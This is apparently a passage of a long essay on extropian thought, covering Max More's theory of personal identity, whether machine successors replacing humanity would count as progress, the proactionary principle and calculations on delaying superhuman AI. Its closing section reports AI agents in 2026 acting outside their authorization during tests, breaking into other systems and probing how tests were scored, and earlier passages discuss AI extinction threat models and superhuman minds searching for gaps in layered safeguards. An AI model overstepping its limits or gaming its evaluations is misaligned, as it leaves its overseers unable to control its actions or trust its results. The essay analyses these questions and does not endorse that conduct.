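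The founders were not rich, though. They were two graduate students who started the Institute with no money, and its members included a software tester and a woman who built film props. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* in the late 2000s, recalled warning the magazine's two backers that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak. One said the same of himself, and the other was unsure about the libertarian streak.

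The billionaires came later. Torres gave Sirius the example of a document from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which suggested buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a catastrophe that killed up to 99.9 per cent of people. That was clearly a plan for the few, but FTX was an effective altruist project. The extropians' nearest equivalent was den Otter's club of contributors.

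The extropians can fairly be blamed for having no plan for people who couldn't pay. They expected prices to fall. If that forecast is wrong, their Principles would produce a future for the wealthy, whether or not anyone wanted it.

### What a line of descent can show

Torres acknowledges that the heirs of extropianism disagree about AI, but Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls the argument between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two groups about an inch apart, and both about three feet from the people who study the harm AI does now.

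How close Yudkowsky is to e/acc depends on what is being compared. Their hopes for the universe in a million years may be similar, since Yudkowsky wants a posthuman future too. They are far apart on what governments should do this year, because he wants a treaty enforced by military strikes and e/acc wants no regulation at all. Former extropians hold positions across this whole range. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence, Bostrom has long put safety before speed, More expects slow adoption and no sudden leap, Prisco likes e/acc, and Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence. Their shared extropian background is compatible with all these positions, so it can't explain why anyone holds one of them.

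In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks more broadly whether the label tells us anything. Few people apply it to themselves, although Marc Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as a schismatic movement in which More tries in vain to guard his own version, while the more influential Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict its core tenets. If that is right, Bostrom got mostly vocabulary and personal contacts from More. Their political views on spontaneous order and a single world power are very far apart.

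Some critics allege a deliberate strategy as well as influence. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, called that movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argued that its leaders and funders had made transhumanism respectable by presenting it as an extension of foreign aid. The same accusation against the extropians would require evidence that More or Bell intended machines to replace people, but according to the surviving record they paid to be frozen so that they could live in the future themselves.

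Torres more or less accepted this. Sirius said that he had heard little in transhumanist circles around 2007 about sacrificing the living to trillions of future people, and Torres agreed. Torres thought that transhumanists had at first cared about the posthuman future because of "their own fate as individuals", and that the emphasis shifted in the 2000s as people in the movement realised how many minds the future could hold. On that account, the extropians' founding years were centred on individuals, and whatever went wrong happened later.

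Some extropians in the 1990s contemplated the replacement of humanity, and some didn't mind it. In 1993 *Extropy* published Moravec's account of humans dwindling away, and in 1998 Yudkowsky asked whether human extinction would be so horrible.

Torres writes that most transhumanists aim "to create or become a completely new species", but creating and becoming are different aims, and the disagreement is about that difference. People who hoped to become posthuman planned to survive, so they would have seen a world of machines with nobody left in it as a failure. People content to create posthumans could call the same world a success. Max More belonged to the first group, but he printed, reviewed and recommended work by the second, and he never revised the Extropian Principles to make extropians choose between the two aims. He can be blamed for that omission, but it does not amount to a plan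 to replace humanity.

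## Whether minds that no one becomes would count as progress

Creating a new species and becoming one could produce the same galaxy of superhuman minds. The two differ only in whether any of those minds used to be one of us, and nobody can tell that without knowing how much a person can change and still be the same person. Max More wrote about exactly this while he was running the Extropy Institute. He finished his doctoral dissertation at the University of Southern California, *The Diachronic Self: Identity, Continuity, Transformation*, in 1995, shortly before version 2.6 of the Principles. ("Diachronic" means "through time".)

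Members of the Extropians list had argued about the subject from the start. In *Identity, copies, and survival*, in December 2000, More asked whether anyone knew how many times they had discussed it since 1991. Three years earlier, Gregory Sullivan had urged Bostrom to link to the dissertation from his website, calling identity a central concern for any being that could radically transform itself.

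### What Parfit argued and what More added

More (2014) reposted the abstract of *The Diachronic Self* on a blog, followed by the chapters. He described the work as filling out the theory of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984.

Most people assume that any future experience either will be theirs or won't. In a 1971 paper Parfit suggested that this assumption makes them more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. He came to believe that a person consists of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events, with no soul or further self behind them. Philosophers call this view *reductionism*. If it is right, asking whether some future person will be me is just asking how that person's mental life relates to mine.

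*The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014) sets out Parfit's two relations:

- *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a belief or desire. It comes in degrees. It is *strong* when the links over a day number at least half of those that hold over a day in nearly everyone's life.
- *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember nothing of being six, but if she remembers being forty, and at forty remembered being six, a chain still runs back to the child.

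On Parfit's account, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person.

More accepted most of this but thought Parfit had said too little about which links matter. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), he ranked memory lowest. He imagined waking up with all of Winston Churchill's memories while remaining timid and uninterested in politics. He argued that he would not be Churchill, because he would interpret the memories through his own character. He thought ordinary beliefs matter little more than memory, dispositions and abilities matter a good deal, and values and long-term projects matter most.

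He adapted a test from the philosopher Stephen White to separate values from desires. Suppose you had a pill that could add, remove or strengthen any of your desires. A value is a desire you would keep, and that many of your other desires support. An alcoholic's craving may be his strongest desire and still fail the test, because it conflicts with his wish to be healthy and keep his job.

More accepted a much wider range of causes. He imagined a group in the year 2330 that rebuilds Francis Bacon from traces he left in the world, and he held that this would be Bacon, who would in effect have jumped forward in time. But if beings in the far future made a copy of every possible person, and one happened to match Bacon exactly, that copy would not be Bacon, because the real Bacon had no part in bringing it about. It would still not be Bacon if it came across an old paper of his and carried out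 an intention written there. More required a causal link that explains both why the later person exists and why they resemble the earlier one.

Under this rule, a program that reconstructed a particular dead woman from her letters and recordings could be her, if it was accurate enough. A program trained on the writing of millions of people is causally connected to all of them, but no single writer's influence explains its character. More's account therefore allows people to reach a posthuman future in some very strange ways, while still allowing for minds that no one became.

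### Losing one per cent a month

Suppose a woman keeps 99 per cent of her psychological features each month and never recovers the ones she loses. After *n* months she has 0.99ⁿ of the features she started with.

| Time | Share of her original features left |
|---|---|
| 69 months (under six years) | 50% |
| 10 years | 30% |
| 50 years | 0.24% |

The chain never breaks. She loses about one feature in 3,000 each day, whereas Parfit's definition would let her lose one in two.

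On More's account, she survives throughout. He wrote that "only continuity is necessary for me to continue existing", though he also found connectedness desirable. He thought she could reasonably care much more than 30 per cent about herself ten years on, for three reasons. She may value her life as a whole, as people do when they marry or start a book that will take many years. Her later self may be closer to the person she wants to be. Or she may value transformation itself, even if she doesn't know where it will lead. He called this position *Transformationism*.

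His best example compares two futures, in each of which you keep 40 per cent of your present attributes. In the first, you have lost the traits you dislike and gained those you wanted. In the second, you have let your abilities decay and acquired traits that horrify you today. You are equally connected to both future selves, but you would save money much more willingly for the first.

Connectedness measures how much of the earlier self remains, not how much has been added, so it doesn't show what share of the later person the old features make up. Max More wanted to keep nearly everything he liked about himself as a small part of someone "magnificently grander than me-now". The 30 per cent left to our woman might be the whole of the later mind or a small part of a much larger one, and her connectedness would be the same in both cases.

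On a stricter view, she should care about her future self only as much as the two are connected. She would then care half as much about herself in six years and hardly at all about herself in fifty, so saving for a pension would be almost like giving money to someone else. Max More argued against this view, though he was not sure that Parfit held it. Parfit had said that neither connectedness nor continuity mattered more than the other, but More thought he stressed connectedness in practice. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* conclude more broadly that if my future self is me only to some degree, then egoism rests on a mistake and I have more reason to weigh everyone's interests equally.

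Other views are stricter still. Parfit (1982) quoted the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who thought that if a person were nothing more than such continuities, we ought not to care whether we live or die, though Parfit called this too strong. If a person is essentially a brain, the woman in the example survives any change of character completely as long as she keeps her brain, but she would die if she uploaded herself, even with every feature intact.

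Oddly for extropians, the strict view that matches concern to connectedness weakens one objection to machine successors. If a woman's own self in the year 3000 would be practically a stranger to her, she loses little by having machines there instead. Only the next few decades of her life would give her a strong reason to object.

More's weighting of values can reduce the calculated loss of connectedness. He declined to give numbers, but if a person's values and projects make up half of her by weight and she never gives them up, she is still 65 per cent connected after ten years and never falls below half. He didn't think anyone could rely on this, however, because a rational person keeps every commitment open to revision. He also admitted that someone who expects a very long life may be unable to value all of it, since she can't conceive of what she will become. For such lives he would settle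 for concern over the longest stretch that human beings now experience, which is a large concession for a movement that wanted to abolish ageing.

### How fast a person can change

Vinge had doubted that anyone would survive a sufficiently rapid improvement. More had already addressed the question in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), where he called Parfit's limit arbitrary. Parfit required at least half the usual psychological connections to hold from one day to the next. More imagined someone who replaces 40 per cent of his characteristics every day. This person stays within Parfit's limit, but after four days he has only 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, of his original characteristics. More thought it unlikely that anyone could survive this intact.

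More proposed instead that a person survives as long as the changes stay within his capacity to assimilate them. Beyond some point the personality disintegrates. This is more realistic about human psychology than a fixed percentage, and it gives extropians a reason to improve themselves gradually. But the test mostly checks whether a mind still holds together. A procedure that turned a man overnight into a different person who was calm and coherent might cause no disintegration. He plainly did not want to count that as survival, since elsewhere he discussed a friend whose old personality someone had destroyed and replaced with an implanted one. He needs to require both coherence and enough of the old character at each step.

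In the same chapter, More explained when a machine becomes part of its user. He imagined a man whose muscles waste away and who straps on a powered exoskeleton. It remains a tool, because he depends on it but it doesn't depend on him. If surgeons wire it into his nerves, it is closer to being part of him, and if it also grows stronger with exercise, it is about as much a part of him as his muscles were. He called this kind of connection *functional integration*, and it requires mutual support, feedback, a tendency to return to balance, and adaptation.

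More thought people exaggerated when they said their pocket organisers were practically a part of them. A brain implant would be different if neurons had grown into it, the person's thinking was spread across brain and implant, and nobody could remove it without disrupting both. By this test, someone who directs a team of AI agents has not merged with them, so she would not survive her death just because they kept running.

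### Three futures

With these distinctions it is possible to compare three ways that the year 3000 might turn out:

- *Unchanged people.* People live as long as they like and in comfort, but with minds much like ours, and intelligence has stopped growing.
- *Transformed people.* The people alive today have improved step by step until they are vastly superhuman. An unbroken chain links each of them to someone who once lived on Earth.
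- *Machine minds.* The galaxy holds minds that no one became, and every human being has died without a continuation.

Suppose that in the year 3000 the transformed people and the machines have the same intelligence and the same thoughts, and differ only in their histories.

More's three definitions of extropy apply to these futures as follows.

| | Unchanged people | Transformed people | Machine minds |
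|---|---|---|---|
| 1996: intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth | Much experience and diversity, little growth | High on every quality | High on most, but on experience only if they are conscious |
| 1998: intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement | Moderate, with a capacity for improvement that they don't use | High on every quality | High on every quality, unless vitality requires life |
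| 2003: intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement, in a living or organizational system | Moderate, but without the drive to improve | High on every quality | High on every quality, as an organizational system if not a living one |

The unchanged people fit the later definitions less well. In 1998 their capacity for improvement still counted, even though they didn't use it, but by 2003 they also needed the drive to improve. The machines fit more easily once experience is no longer listed.

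None of the three versions of the definition gives weight to history. Since the machines and the transformed people are alike in the year 3000, they have the same amount of extropy under each version. A reader who measures progress by extropy would have to call the two futures equally good.

A person-first reader would rank the transformed people highest, the unchanged people next and the machines last, but might put the unchanged people first if they all wanted to live that way. A growth-first reader would rank the transformed people and the machines together at the top, with the unchanged people at the bottom. The two readers can work together toward a future of transformed people, as the extropians did. They disagree about whether anything went wrong in a galaxy of brilliant machines, and whether a comfortable humanity that never got any cleverer would have been preferable.

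The machine future divides them because it is the only one of the three in which intelligence grows as much as it could and no one now alive shares in that growth.

A person who changes by one per cent a month has none of her original features after a thousand years. The only thing she has that a machine lacks is a chain of changes leading back to someone she no longer resembles. The growth-first reader can reasonably ask why that chain should matter so much.

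I think the best answer on the person-first side is that no woman on the chain ever faced losing her projects, her friends and everything she hoped to see. Each year she kept nearly all of what she had and gained something she wanted. In the machine future, each person did lose all of that on a particular day, and no later mind got it back for them. The chain matters because of the lives that make it up, even if the mind at the far end has forgotten them. This answer also explains why More, who cared more about continuity than Parfit did, could accept such extensive change without accepting replacement.

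More would count a machine that was a person the same way he counted a human, so a person-first reader might think the best galaxy would contain both such machines and transformed people. On this view, minds that no one became are a problem only if they replace the people who were already here.

### Whether our values would be enough

More supplied an argument that the other side could use. The philosopher Raymond Martin had imagined a safe, painless operation that would turn you at once into the person you most want to be. The greater the change, the more of your memories you would lose, and after a large enough change you would no longer exist, according to most theories of personal identity. Martin thought most people would have the operation, and he concluded that becoming who we want to be matters more to us than surviving.

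More replied that most people could have the operation and survive, because memory is a small part of a person and anyone's ideal self would have the values that made it ideal. He granted that the operation would replace some people, and that some of them, possibly many, would still choose it. From this he concluded that we care most about the continuation of our values, and less about our identity as a whole.

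A growth-first reader can now say that machines that carry on our values would preserve what matters most in survival. She can also draw on Parfit's attitude to his own death, which he found less bad once he saw that it would leave some relations intact, since people would remember him and have thoughts influenced by his. Machines trained on human writing could provide relations of that kind indefinitely.

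More rejected the comfort that Parfit took in reductionism. He wrote that he had thought about it for hundreds of hours and valued his continued existence no less. Biologists once believed that living things contained a vital force, and when they gave up that belief, nobody decided that living things weren't alive. Likewise, More argued, discovering that we are made of memories, desires and values doesn't make losing them any less bad.

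His remark about values is harder to answer, but it doesn't fully support the growth-first reader. Some of what people value can happen without them. If a mother wants her daughter to be happy, someone else can see to it, but if she wants to watch her daughter grow up, nobody can do that for her. Most people have many values of the second kind, and self-transformation, the value More prized most, is also of that kind. A machine that shares it will transform itself, not me. Martin's story also differs from the machine future because the person who disappears chose the operation, which fulfils their own ideal, whereas no one in the machine future need have chosen anything.

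### The argument from children

The reply that cultural descent is enough does not depend on machines sharing all our values, because children often don't share their parents'. Hal Finney gave a short version on the list in 2001. Laid out more fully, it has four steps:

1. Parents do not become their children. No chain of memories and intentions runs from one to the other.
2. People don't think that humanity has failed because every generation so far has died and left the world to the next.
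3. Machines that grow out of human culture descend from us as children do, except that they inherit ideas instead of genes.
4. So a future that belongs to such machines is no more a failure than one that belongs to our great-grandchildren.

The third step is stronger than it may look. Adopted children inherit no genes from the people who raise them, yet few people consider them lesser heirs. More made a related point when he compared persons with offspring in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*. People once didn't know why children resemble their parents, and learning about genes didn't change how they felt, because they cared about their children's characteristics and their relationships with them. If the mechanism doesn't matter, it shouldn't matter that the machines are made of silicon. But the comparison doesn't extend to relationships, because parents know their children, quarrel with them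 and watch what they do, while the machines would have no relationship with any of us after the last human died.

The usual objection is that children do not require their parents' deaths. If a couple learned that having a baby would kill them and everyone in their town, they wouldn't see it as an ordinary way to start a family. They might accept their own deaths, but they could not make that choice for their neighbours.

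But machines could replace us without killing anyone. Everybody might live out a natural lifespan, decide not to have children and leave the world to the machines. Anyone who opposes successors only because they might murder us would have no objection to this version.

An extropian would still object to machines replacing people, because extropians hoped to stay alive and so didn't take it for granted that children must replace their parents. If medicine could keep parents alive, their children would live alongside them, and machines could do the same. Devoted parents don't think the arrival of their children makes up for anyone's death.

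A reader who puts growth first may be unmoved, because she never claimed that the dead get anything in return. Her disagreement with the other side is no longer about children. She thinks the world is going well if intelligence keeps growing. To her, the deaths are sad, but every earlier advance also involved deaths.

### What evidence could settle

What the movement meant by progress is partly a historical question, and the dissertation is good evidence of its founder's views in the mid-1990s. He distinguished becoming someone else's equal or better from being replaced by someone better, and he spent much of two chapters arguing that people who improve themselves are normally doing the first. But he was asking what a person has reason to want for his own future, not what would make the universe better, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think that a galaxy of machines would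 be very good.

The wording of the Principles also supports this reading but doesn't prove it. In version 3.0 More called for science to speed up "our move from human to a transhuman or posthuman condition", which suggests that existing humans would make the change themselves. The subtitle of version 3.11 describes a framework for "continuously improving the human condition", which would be a strange description of a future without any former humans. The 1998 sentence about humanity as a transitory stage counts against this reading.

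The early archives of the list may hold better evidence. A message from More or Bell that described a machine future with no human survivors, and called it either a triumph or a disaster, would be more useful than another comparison of drafts. So would a letter explaining why More took "experience" out of the definition in 1998. One could also ask the surviving members to rank the three futures now, but after thirty years, and with superhuman AI in the news every day, their answers might reflect their current views more than the ones they held in 1996.

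Different members probably meant different things. Even a clear statement from the founder wouldn't settle the question for everyone, because in version 3.11 More told each reader to reject, modify or affirm the principles separately.

Evidence could also settle, at least in principle, much about any actual machine future, including how the last people died, whether they consented, whether some program preserved anyone's character, and whether the machines have experiences. That last question would be very hard to answer, but the answer would change some minds. Someone who judges by total happiness would agree with the growth-first reader if the machines were happy and disagree if they felt nothing.

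Even if the two readers agreed about all of this, he would still say that the galaxy with the unbroken chains was better, and she would still say that the two were equally good. She could ask him whether a person who remembers nothing of her first century has gained much from having lived through it. He could ask her whether she would be just as pleased with machines that designed ever better machines and never experienced anything. If she said no, she would be valuing experience as well as intelligence, and would have to explain why the experiences of people now alive count for so little. If she said yes, he could not point to any fact she had overlooked.

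## Whether to accept the risk of superhuman AI or wait

People can decide whether to build superhuman AI without first agreeing on what would be best for the galaxy it might fill. Superhuman AI could save everyone now alive from ageing or kill them all. Max More has long held that refusing a technology is also dangerous, and he developed a method for comparing the dangers of using and refusing a technology years before anyone had to apply it to AI.

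### The proactionary principle

More's method grew out of the Extropy Institute's 2004 online summit, whose participants wanted an alternative to the *precautionary principle*. Several international treaties had adopted some form of that principle. In the strong form given in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder, covering only serious or irreversible damage and calling only for cost-effective measures.

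More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft for public comment, objected to every version of the precautionary principle. He argued that people who rely on it imagine the worst a new technology could do and assume that doing without the technology is harmless. In his view, they forget that nature kills people too, and that a rule which makes a country poorer also makes its citizens less healthy. He preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause in proportion to how foreseeable it was. He thought that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. These objections fit the Wingspread wording better than the Rio wording, which asks for precautions to be cost-effective and so requires counting their cost.

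More kept revising his replacement. The draft had seven rules, and *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), version 1.2, announces nine and then lists ten. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, a message to the Extropians list that November, called it the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. The clearest set is in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Those who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof.
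2. Use objective and explicit methods, with disinterested experts and published forecasts.
3. Consider every option, including doing nothing, and count the benefits lost by giving a technology up.
4. Take into account the interests of everyone affected, and let them contribute.
5. Keep the method as simple as the other rules allow.
6. Deal with immediate threats before remote ones, proven before hypothetical, and irreversible before passing.
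7. Consider restrictions only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable, and keep them narrow and proportionate.
8. Respect differences in values, and let people make their own informed trade-offs whenever feasible.
9. Judge technological and natural risks on the same basis.
10. Set a time to reconsider the decision.

The rules about lost benefits and natural risks support building superhuman AI, because ageing is a natural risk and an AI that cured it would bring an enormous benefit. The priorities in the sixth rule conflict on this question. Ageing is immediate and proven, while extinction by AI is hypothetical, but extinction is the most irreversible harm. More did not say which priority should come first.

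Several of More's rules also work only if people survive to apply them. He allowed regulators to discount a harm if people could adapt to it, preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, and wanted people to learn by acting. Nobody can adapt to extinction, compensate its victims or reconsider the decision afterwards. More's principle doesn't rule out restrictions on AI, but people who want them must first show that the danger is significantly probable.

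### Existential opportunity and David Wood's reply

More applied the principle to AI in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He wanted people to weigh the good that superhuman AI could do as well as the danger. He also doubted the danger, because extinction by AI seemed to require many things to be true at once. He quoted a list of these conditions by the writer Rohit Krishnan, which says the AI must be truly intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable and unique, and must also have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people.

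If each of these eight conditions has a 50 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 43 per cent, so the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities assumed. The conditions are also not independent. An AI that improves itself and acts in the world is much more likely to be uncontrollable than one that does neither.

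Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways. Its makers may misconfigure it, someone may hack it, it may meet a situation nobody foresaw, or it may interact badly with other AIs. He argued for adding the probabilities of these failures, which gives a larger number. Four independent failures with a 5 per cent chance each would give a total risk of about 19 per cent.

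More answered in the comments that this criticism had made him reflect the most. He had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and had listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster instead. He thought Wood's method made sense for the full range of AI risks, but his own essay had been about one scenario of doom. Both methods are valid, and an estimate can use them together by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions that each route to disaster requires, then combining the routes. Some of Krishnan's conditions apply only to some routes. For example, Moravec's market of competing AIs could displace people without any AI being unique or deceiving anyone.

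Wood also thought More had reduced the choice to stopping AI out of fear or rushing towards its benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a place to build a bridge. More disputed this account of his essay, which had ended with measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He wanted the law to hold the makers and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, and gave American nuclear regulation as an example of how such agencies do harm. He argued that they follow their own incentives and that the industries they regulate tend to capture them.

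More's measures don't account for Wood's distinction between harm and ruin. Society can let companies make mistakes that cause local harm, because people learn from them and courts can award damages, but no court can award damages after a ruin that kills everyone. Liability might still reduce the risk of ruin indirectly by making companies careful about smaller failures of the same kind. However, if a disaster that killed thousands would already bankrupt a company, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid one that would kill billions.

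### What a year's wait costs

Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, describes an argument he often hears from people who want superhuman AI soon. They admit that it might kill everybody, but argue that ageing certainly will without it, and that each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths.

Over a year that comes to 36.5 million people, or 0.45 per cent of the 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone is *p* if people build it now and *q* if they build it a year later. If they build it now, a share 1 − *p* of the living can expect to survive. If they wait, 0.45 per cent die in the meantime, and the share is 0.9955 × (1 − *q*). Waiting saves more lives when

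*p* − *q* > 0.0045 × (1 − *q*).

When the risk is small, waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.45 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough when the risk is large, because the AI might have killed many of the people who die during the wait.

The calculation assumes that superhuman AI would end ageing at once, that nothing else would, and that only people now alive count. The first assumption matters less than it seems to. The table shows how much a year's wait must reduce a small risk to be worthwhile under different assumptions. The second row uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026).

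| What superhuman AI would do | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| End all deaths from ageing at once | 0.45 points |
| End all deaths from any cause at once | 0.76 points |
| End ageing, but only after ten years | 0.47 points |
| Have one chance in four of ending ageing, counting deaths | 0.11 points |
| Have one chance in four of ending ageing, counting years of life | 0.41 points |

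Even if the cure took ten years to develop, the answer would hardly change, because building the AI a year later would still delay the cure by a year. Doubt about whether there would be a cure reduces the number of lives that speed can save, so it matters a great deal to someone who counts deaths, but much less to someone who counts years of life lost. Bostrom estimates that people free of ageing could expect to live 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 more years now. With a one in four chance of a cure, a person who dies of ageing this year loses 350 expected years, nearly as many as the 380 lost by a person killed by AI.

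The assumption that only superhuman AI can end ageing matters more. If ordinary medicine would end ageing in twenty years, even a very long wait for superhuman AI would cause the deaths of at most about 9 per cent of the people now alive. Anyone who wants to minimise deaths should then refuse a 10 per cent risk of extinction if waiting could remove it.

Wood wants to make that alternative credible. He is executive director of a foundation that tests combinations of treatments on middle-aged mice, aiming to at least double their remaining lifespan. The human equivalent would be people who start treatment at 50 living to 110 on average instead of 80. The first experiment combined four treatments, whose effects added up but fell short of the goal, and the second will combine eight. Wood hypothesizes that people tolerate more risk from AI because they think ageing is hopeless, and would tolerate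 less if the mice did well. He has an interest in saying so, since the post asks for donations. But he is right that people lose less by waiting if there is progress against ageing, whatever happens with AI.

Cryonics gives extropians another reason to wait. A frozen person loses little by waiting decades for revival, provided the company that stores the body survives, but loses any chance of revival if AI kills everyone. Extropians who trust cryonics more should therefore worry less about dying before superhuman AI arrives.

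### Surgery and Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He thought this was a better comparison than Russian roulette, where the player can put the gun down and go on living.

In his simplest model, people either build it now or never do. With a chance *x* of immediate extinction, building it increases life expectancy if

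(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. Most of that startling number comes from the 1,400 years. If AI only raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom also pointed out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and he made some of his later models more cautious for that reason.

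He then let people choose when to launch, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Under his formula, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *m*₁) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is the chance after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom set *m* at one in forty, or 2.5 per cent, so that people have forty years left on average. If research removes a tenth of the risk every year, the formula says to launch at a risk of 19 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, people should wait only eight months.

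But on Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, only 0.76 per cent of people die each year, far fewer than 2.5 per cent. The rate is lower because most people die in old age instead of facing the same risk throughout their forty years. At that rate, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 6 per cent, after about eleven years, or slightly sooner if one allows for the ageing of people now alive. Bostrom's more elaborate models also start from 2.5 per cent, so they exaggerate the harm of a short wait.

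One of those models gives a good reason to pause late. Researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the system to test, so Bostrom expected rapid progress in the first weeks and months, then diminishing returns. He summed up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until the capability exists, then pause for months or a few years before full use. He warned that a badly designed pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or drive the work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous jump when progress resumed, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

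Bostrom deliberately counted only people now alive. In a note, he cited his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as showing that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and one also counts everyone who might live later. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1 per cent of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by a little more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only people now alive would reject such a delay, because all of those people would die long before it ended.

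Taking future people into account doesn't always favour a long delay, because other disasters could strike during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of AI against those other dangers and found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. In the model, selfish people should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may therefore not always make humanity safer, because selfish developers might use them to launch sooner.

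On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote its surgery metaphor to argue for speed and forget its assumptions. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a more plausible view, and that its stance toward living people is not the whole truth. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless read it as an argument for accelerationism, which he found abhorrent. He was 58, and wrote that he wanted to reach 65 without AI killing him.

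### The panel of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions online. Mindplex's reporter, who had been on the Extropians list and described himself as firmly pro-AI, called the debate an extropian revival festival. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) covers the arguments in more detail, but it appears to be a machine-written summary, so its quotations are less reliable than a transcript's.

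More argued that everyone is dying of ageing, so a ban on AI could also cause deaths by delaying a cure. He thought only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. He didn't see why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running short of good training data. This doubt weakens his first argument as well as Yudkowsky's. If current AI can't produce a superhuman mind, pausing it wouldn't prevent extinction and would deprive few people of a cure for ageing.

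Yudkowsky held that any superintelligence whose workings people can't inspect would end in disaster. He answered More's point about variety by saying that an AI with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would be as bad as one with a single objective. His example was Bill Gates, who wants many things but won't give you a billion dollars. Yudkowsky had more hope for enhancing humans, who mostly start out friendly. He imagined a hundred extremely paranoid uploaded people altering one member of the group, watching what changed, and working carefully towards superintelligence. This is close to what the extropians wanted, except that he would stop everyone else from reaching superintelligence first.

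Sandberg expected to get by with several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If each of five layers stopped four in five failures, and the layers failed independently, only about one failure in 3,000 would get through. Yudkowsky wanted more than approximate safety, and a superhuman mind looking for a way out would search for places where the holes do line up. Sandberg admitted that the layers would eventually fail, but he hoped there would be enough of them. He thought AI might fall somewhere between nuclear weapons, which require control from above, and computer viruses, which companies and volunteers keep in check.

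Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people take account of what machines prefer as well as controlling them. She compared this to trade, where someone who takes every dime soon has no trading partners. Her argument is sensible if the machines still need something from us, but a far superior machine might not need anything we have.

Near the end, Vita-More said that the four were good people who had known one another for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky said, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." He was largely right about the panel, because none of them wanted machines to wipe out humanity, and More would presumably oppose building a machine he was sure would kill everyone.

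People who agree on the facts could still disagree about when to build superhuman AI. Suppose two people both believe that the risk is 5 per cent now and will be 4.8 per cent next year. The one who counts only the living should build now, because the 0.2-point reduction is smaller than the 0.45-point loss from a year's ageing, while the one who counts a billion years of future people should wait. Those who put growth first would disagree with both about what counts as the risk, since they would not see the end of humanity by itself as a loss.

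### What AI agents did in 2026

In the months after the panel, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had acted outside their authorization during tests and training, and that some had broken into other organisations' systems. METR investigated one of these cases and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They apparently were not trying to hurt anyone, which is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

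These incidents also change how More's rules apply, because the rules rank hypothetical threats below proven ones. In 2023 people could still call an AI escaping its operators' control hypothetical, but by 2026 it was a proven threat on a small scale. More put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and these incidents provide part of that proof.

The evidence doesn't show that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. People discovered the intrusions, stopped the agents and survived to investigate them, which is how More expected people to learn. Each incident can raise one's estimate of the present danger, Bostrom's *p*, and also speed up the research that reduces it, which raises his *r*. Both changes could favour a pause, so long as the companies use the time to fix what went wrong.

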